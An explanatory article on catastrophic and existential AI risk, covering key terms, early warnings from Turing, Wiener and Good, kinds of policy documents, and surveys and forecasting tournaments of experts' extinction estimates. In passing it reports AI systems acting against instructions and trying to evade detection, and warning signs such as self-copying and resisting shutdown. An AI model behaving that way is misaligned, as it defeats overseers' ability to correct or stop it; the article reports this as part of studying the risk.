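# Concern about catastrophic AI risk among researchers, public figures and policymakers, and its expression in official documents

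## What the concern is, and the kinds of text that express it

Concern about catastrophic AI risk is the worry that advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, in the worst case by killing everyone. A few mathematicians voiced it in the 1950s and 1960s. Since about 2014, AI researchers, heads of AI companies, politicians and governments have taken it up in surveys, open letters, declarations and laws. Others in the field disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (a leading prize in computing) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, publicly rejected the warning about extinction that the other two signed in 2023, as Bengio (2023) recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. People who share the worry do not all fear the same event, and they use similar-sounding terms to mean different things.

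### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the loosest of these terms. It means a risk of harm on a very large scale, and each author or legislature decides how large. California's lawmakers set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused several billion dollars in property damage could therefore count as a catastrophe in California, even though it would not threaten human survival.

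Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die, which is much narrower than the risk of catastrophe in general. An engineered virus that killed a billion people would be worse than any disaster on record and would pass every threshold in use for catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive it.

Existential risk includes more than extinction. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts as existential any risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He grades disasters by how badly they hurt people and how many generations they affect. The Spanish flu and the two world wars don't meet the definition, because they hardly show on a graph of world population and later generations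 recovered. Permanent disempowerment does, even if nobody dies. If AI systems came to run the economy and the armed forces, kept everyone fed, and never handed power back, a lawmaker who counted only deaths and financial losses would see no harm, but people would have permanently lost their say over the future.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives another reason not to equate existential catastrophe with extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is dying out early. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth, whatever its species. On a strict reading, humanity would not be extinct if machines killed every human and then flourished, and Bostrom would have to judge that outcome by the quality of what the machines went on to do. In the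 public statements, extinction simply means the death of all humans.

Bostrom puts existential risk in a separate category partly because of the number of future lives at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live lives of normal length. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists, and many philosophers dispute these assumptions. Someone who rejects both can still fear extinction for the sake of the people now alive, but would have less reason to treat it as different in kind from a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

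"Loss of control" describes an event without specifying how much harm follows. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two official definitions. The first International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned survey of the science, defines it as a scenario in which people no longer control one or more AI systems and have "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A laboratory that could not reliably shut down one model for a day would have a problem of this kind under the EU's definition, but not under the report's if its engineers could see how to regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical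 industries and did not find one.

The term "systemic risk" is even more confusing because its meaning differs between documents. The EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice lists loss of control among them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for such things as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and classes loss of control as a malfunction.

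"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies already sell products that a law on frontier AI would cover, while a call to prohibit superintelligence is about systems they might build. Much of the dispute is over whether, and how soon, work on frontier models will lead to superintelligence.

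### Two routes to catastrophe

People can use AI to do harm on purpose, relying on it for skills they lack, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, named biological weapons as an example at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These tests provide some evidence of the danger but do not demonstrate it. The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, since the companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and groups associated with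 states already use AI tools in their operations.

The other route does not require anyone to intend harm. Developers build a system to pursue a goal that turns out to differ from what they wanted, and the system is capable enough that they cannot stop or correct it in time. Researchers who assess this risk study what a system can do, how often it does it, and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the warning signs they track, including AI systems that copy themselves without help or resist being shut down. At the September meeting, Bengio told the diplomats that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. This is evidence that some systems tend to act against their developers' wishes, but not that anyone has permanently lost control of one.

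The routes can also overlap, because somebody might deliberately build what Bengio calls a "rogue AI", a dangerous and powerful system that carries out harmful goals whether or not a human intended the outcome. At the UN, he also named concentration of power as a threat, in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else.

### Early warnings

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave an early version of the argument on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Most of his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), disputes the common claim that no machine can think for you. At the end, he said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, but he did not explain how this would happen.

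Much of the present worry about AI acting against human intent builds on *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began with a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had written it. He saw two difficulties with such machines. The first is that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is of no use. The second is that a machine may pursue a purpose different from the one people intended. He warned that a machine trained on war games might learn to win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted. Because speed makes a mistake about purpose hard to repair,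 he concluded that people had better be sure they had given the machine the purpose they desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of runaway improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The current term for AI systems repeatedly building more capable AI systems is "recursive self-improvement". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In his best-known line, Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile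 enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Popular accounts, such as Gizmodo's, often omit that condition.

These specialists' speculations reached a wide public only in 2014. In May of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

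In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He asked whether people could use their one advantage, making the first move, to make an intelligence explosion survivable.

In October 2014 Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, took a question from the audience at MIT. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as answering that if he had to guess at the greatest existential threat to humanity, "it's probably that", meaning AI. In December the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* omitted the guess and the "probably", reporting Musk's warning that AI is "our biggest existential threat". The article mainly covers Hawking's remark that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", which he made in answer to a question about the software that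 helped him speak. It also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge for "a decently long time".

### Kinds of document and their force

Statements made in an interview are not binding, but official documents vary in how binding they are. The same phrase can create a legal duty in one document and be only a polite gesture in another.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and authorities can penalise companies that break it. California's Senate Bill 53 is a statute, and the EU's AI Act, formally a regulation, has the same kind of force across the member states. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

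An executive order is an instruction from a president to government agencies. In the United States it must rest on powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and it affects companies mainly through what the agencies then do. The next president can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

In a non-binding declaration, governments endorse a text without taking on legal duties. Examples include *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders from several continents signed, and the Paris Call of November 2026. Dutch officials filed their copy of the Paris Call, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), under "Diplomatic statement". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that companies also signed it, and that the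 French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Almost any non-binding declaration is open to that complaint. Such declarations do, however, record wording that governments with different interests were willing to endorse.

A commissioned scientific report has a different sort of authority. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts of the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless had full discretion over the content. They make no specific policy recommendations, and they include a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It is therefore a common mistake to quote the report as what 30 governments believe.

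A strategy paper sets out what a government intends to do. It creates no duties for companies, and a new government can abandon it. It is still good evidence of the government's priorities, because officials plan budgets and programmes around it.

A phrase's position in a document also matters. The operative text sets out duties or makes requests, and it often follows a preamble that gives the reasons. In EU laws, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble are called recitals. American statutes often open with "findings" that serve a similar purpose. Judges may consult a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital has no binding force of its own, so a danger mentioned only in a recital doesn't oblige any company to act.

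The Finnish page has the same division, though it has no legal force. The leaders first say that AI must remain under human control, then "call for" three measures concerning testing, common standards and a possible international institution. Even the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, came with a preamble more than twice its length, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out.

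### Timeline

- 3 July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2 December 2014: Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race.
- January 2017: Researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, draw up the Asilomar AI Principles.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction.
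- 1 November 2023: Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England.
- January 2024: The research group AI Impacts publishes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: Bengio and a team of experts publish the first International AI Safety Report.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs Senate Bill 53.
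- 21 September 2026: National leaders publish *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.
- 9 November 2026: The French presidency publishes the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

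## The survey that asks AI researchers how likely extinction is

In early January 2024, several news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The outlets reported the number correctly but were imprecise about what it measured. It was the median, so half the respondents answered 5% or higher, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

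Earlier polls were small. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked computer scientists about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, and about half of those who answered called it negligible. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): participants in two sets of conferences they had organised or hosted, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 replies from 549 people (31%). On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to an "existential catastrophe" in the long run, assuming that machines came to match people in most professions. This average depended on the mix of groups, since the figure was only 8% among the most-cited authors but 24% among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who sent 72 of the 170 replies.

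### Who receives the survey, and how

The Expert Survey draws its list from publication records, so its organisers choose the venues but not the individuals. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, the year before, and 738 replied (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, describes the much larger 2023 wave. The team took about 21,800 names from the 2022 output of five conferences and one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them.

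AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) began with a pilot. The organisers offered one random group of 1,003 researchers $50, or an equal donation to charity, and a second group of 1,003 nothing. The first group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everybody. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and they paid well for it to bring in people who had no particular wish to talk about the future of AI.

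The invitation was vague for the same reason. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier waves, so recipients could have found out more. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, after several reminders. By then 1,607 addresses had failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people had answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

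The survey software sent most questions to a random subset of respondents, so no one saw every question. This kept the questionnaire short and let the organisers test several wordings on comparable groups. Because only chance decided who saw which wording, a large gap between two groups' answers must be a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording caused it.

Framing strongly affected forecasts of timing. Grace and her colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years had a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 17 years, while for those given years and asked for probabilities it was 34 years. Another group was asked about machines that could do every occupation. Although an occupation seems to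 be little more than a set of tasks, this group's forecast reached 50% only in 2116, compared with 2047 for every task.

### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For one, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

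The other question came in three versions, each about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half the respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and a quarter estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. The remaining quarter received the first version with "within the next 100 years" added. Because all three versions include disempowerment, they measure existential risk rather than extinction alone.

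| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Answers | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control" AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances" within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 | 41% |

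The medians, numbers of answers and shares come from the journal article, which shows the means for the last three questions only as bars on a chart. Their exact values come from the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The last column is the source of the much-quoted finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Each end of that range comes from a different question, so it is not a margin of error. The lowest share comes from the question about five outcomes. Respondents who had to divide 100 points among the five outcomes gave the worst one 9% on average. The same people gave between 14% and 19% when they had only one number to fill in. The format probably explains some of that gap, and some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad".

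Answers to the extinction questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% for the broad version and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% for the control version. On the question about five outcomes, the mean for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the median has been 5% in every published wave since 2016.

In every row of the table the mean is about two or three times the median. A set of nine invented answers shows how that happens:

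0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 70%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum, 143, divided by nine, or about 15.9%. About half of that sum comes from the person who said 70%. If that person had said 10%, the mean would have dropped to about 9% and the median would not have changed. The real answers are similarly lopsided, with most of them low and a long tail of high ones. One respondent in ten put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

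The same answers therefore give two quite different numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, quotes the mean of 14.4% and calls it "extinction risk", while the January headlines used the median of 5%. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives the very worried minority its full weight, which makes sense if their guesses are as good as anyone else's. Describing either number as the risk of extinction is a larger problem than the choice between them. In her *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace (2025) concedes that she cannot tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, that there is some evidence the share is low, and that summaries mentioning only extinction can mislead.

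### Why the narrower question drew the higher answer

The median estimate was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. The first can't be more likely than the second, which also includes cases where people stay in control, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups from the same population should have given consistent answers.

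Part of the puzzle arises because people tend to pick round numbers when they estimate small probabilities, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10% and few lie between. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. Once that share passes half, the median must be at least 10%. Likewise, changing the fifth person's invented answer from 5% to 10% would double the median but raise the mean only from 15.9% to 16.4%.

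Arithmetic does not fully explain the difference between the two sets of answers. Their means differ by 3.2 percentage points, more than two and a half times the gap that chance alone would typically produce given the spread of the answers. The 2022 respondents showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent and do not explain the reversal. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to picture, and psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story more likely than a general one that includes it. The wording is also ambiguous. A hurried respondent could have thought the question was how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control, and would then have been right to give a higher number.

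The reversal weakens an argument by Grace. She reasons that if one group of researchers sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within a century, and another sees at least a 5% chance from a more specific cause, then researchers as a whole must see at least a 5% chance from all causes at any time. Applied to the 10% answer, the same logic would put the total at 10% or more, but the people asked the broad question directly said 5%. It is safer to say that the typical respondent's answer lay between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording.

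### The objections and the replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them start from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not all AI researchers accept. He argues that almost any set of answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

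His point about the assumption applies to the question on five outcomes, which begins with it, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't contain it and drew higher average estimates. Grace adds that half the respondents rated more everyday dangers before extinction came up. Of those, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. The questionnaire also did not make respondents uniformly pessimistic, since 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of those who answered a question about other people's worries, 55% attributed those worries largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

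Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, or what the AI can do and when. The version about control does include a loose mechanism, and it did not make respondents any less worried. But he is right that a probability for such a vague event is hard to interpret.

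Other critics point to the 2023 survey's funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, says that some people in AI are uneasy about letting that movement set the agenda. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the funding obliged her to introduce it.

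The survey team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can redo the analysis. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that someone manipulated the results, but a weaker one to the concern that the survey serves an agenda. Funders who care about extinction pay for surveys about it, and open data can't correct for questions that the survey left out.

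The most serious statistical objection is non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Of the researchers whom the 2023 invitation reached, 85% did not answer. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the Expert Survey, against 16.2% among the researchers. Self-selection explains only part of this gap, because the audience was also a different population, answered in a different format, and had more than two further years of AI progress to think about.

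A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Surveys with more than 20,000 invitations tend to get about 10%, and Grace notes that a more recent one by University College London got 4%. The more important question is whether the people who replied differ from those who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior, or more eager to be heard.

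Grace and colleagues tested for this by looking up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Mitchell was right about seniority, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. But those who did reply held much the same opinions as everyone else, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, so their median was just under 5%.

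Mitchell also complained that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The organisers have no data to answer this. Researchers who had published at the four venues added in 2023 held similar views to the other respondents, but those venues are also mainly technical.

The organisers asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Only about 10% of respondents had given the matter "a great deal" of thought. These results are the organisers' best evidence that an influx of worried enthusiasts did not produce the median.

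This check does not detect the opposite problem, that some people decline because they object to the questions or to the whole subject. Dietterich declined because he found the questions slanted, though he liked some of them and wanted more research on the risks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire", and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer and got three replies, too few to draw conclusions from. For the 2024 wave, Grace gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two of them wrote, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

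In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of those who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone the invitation reached would have been below 5%. A nine-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. It might lower the median to 3% or 4%, but even that would be far from showing that AI researchers dismiss the risk.

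The last objection is that AI researchers have no special skill at predicting the future, and the survey's organisers largely agree. Grace and colleagues write that specialists in many subjects forecast poorly, and that their own respondents disagree so widely that most must be far wrong. They also cite a study in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as the chance of dying by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the researchers who answered 5% meant a tiny probability, because anyone rounding such a small number would have put 0% or 1%.

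Grace argues that the survey is useful whether or not its estimates are any good, because it refutes people who used to say that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments deciding how strictly to regulate AI already rely on somebody's guess about the future. Dietterich would rather see funding go to a careful assessment of each risk, which respondents do not carry out in a quarter of an hour. Grace recommends something similar. She thinks the results call for more dedicated analysis and that nobody should act on the exact numbers. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread among AI researchers, but it does little to establish that the true probability of catastrophe is 5%.

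### What has come out since

The 2023 answers were collected in October of that year and may be out of date, since respondents' views on timing were already shifting fast. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which respondents saw even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved another thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The median probability of extinction did not change over the same period, so it is hard to guess whether it has since risen, fallen or stayed the same.

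The 2024 wave should help answer that, but its results do not appear to have come out. Grace wrote on 31 October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog listed no newer post in May 2026. No later wave seems to have been published either. Specialists still rely on the old figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, gives the 2047 date as a key finding, while warning about framing and selection effects in such surveys.

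In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% said faster progress would. The 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an answer, so the two results do not measure quite the same thing.

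## How the estimate changes with who is asked

Since 2022, other organisers have put similar questions to forecasters with a record of accuracy, people who work on AI safety, and a mixed panel of technologists, policy advisers and risk specialists. The groups' median estimates of the chance of an extinction-scale outcome this century range from well under 1% to 25%, compared with 5% among researchers who publish at AI conferences.

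### A tournament for experts and forecasters

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, opened a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually accurately, mostly in politics and economics and no more than two years ahead. The other 80 were experts on various threats to humanity, about 30 of whom answered as AI specialists. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers until the end of October.

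The organisers defined the outcomes more tightly than the Expert Survey did. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people, so disempowerment did not count. Catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute's staff, gives these medians:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
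|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. The experts were not a neutral sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

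Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants also guessed what the others would forecast and earned more for guessing well. Among both superforecasters and experts, the best guessers were less worried than their colleagues. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the other participants more than insight into AI.

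### Why argument hardly closed the gap

The institute offered participants money for persuading others, yet few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. Forecasters will soon be embarrassed by mistakes about next year, but not by mistakes about 2100. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

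Some participants had a simpler explanation. They had argued through written comments with teammates they knew mostly as anonymous usernames. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second study, which gave participants a better chance to talk. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI spent eight weeks reading background material and debating online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates changed little. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried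 group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even those changes to the discussions.

The two groups also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried). But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

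On the original question, the worried group's final estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. When the organisers extended the deadline to a thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. The sceptics may therefore expect much the same harm as the worried group, but centuries later. These estimates do not show what experts in general think, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and found the worried ones through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

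Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, which allows a limited test of who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcome, and experts 24.6%.

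Those misses matter for the extinction forecasts because the superforecasters' low figures rest partly on expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore raise the superforecasters' estimates, but not to the experts' level. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-term risks.

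### A standing panel

Since June 2025 the institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions every month. The panel has more than 300 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. It covers a wider range of professions than the tournament's AI experts.

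The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts of severe harm from AI, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question used a low threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%, while the median member of the public put it at 35%. People who think AI extinction very unlikely can still expect AI to cause a serious disaster, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks.

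Another question defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, almost the same definition as in the 2022 tournament. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2%. In the rapid scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the median was 10%. An overall estimate would have to weight the scenarios by their likelihood, but even the rapid figure is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming any particular rate of progress. The new estimates were lower even though AI had progressed faster in the intervening four years than either camp had predicted. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited a different set of experts.

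The same people answered for both scenarios, so differences between respondents cannot explain the gap. Panellists on all sides reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

### People who work on the problem

The highest estimates come from specialists in existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI authors.

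The two groups answered similar questions. The summit's deadline was more than 20 years earlier than the Expert Survey's 100-year limit, which should have lowered the summit attendees' answers slightly. Most of the difference between 5% and 25% must therefore come from who answered, although the attendees had also seen two more years of AI progress.

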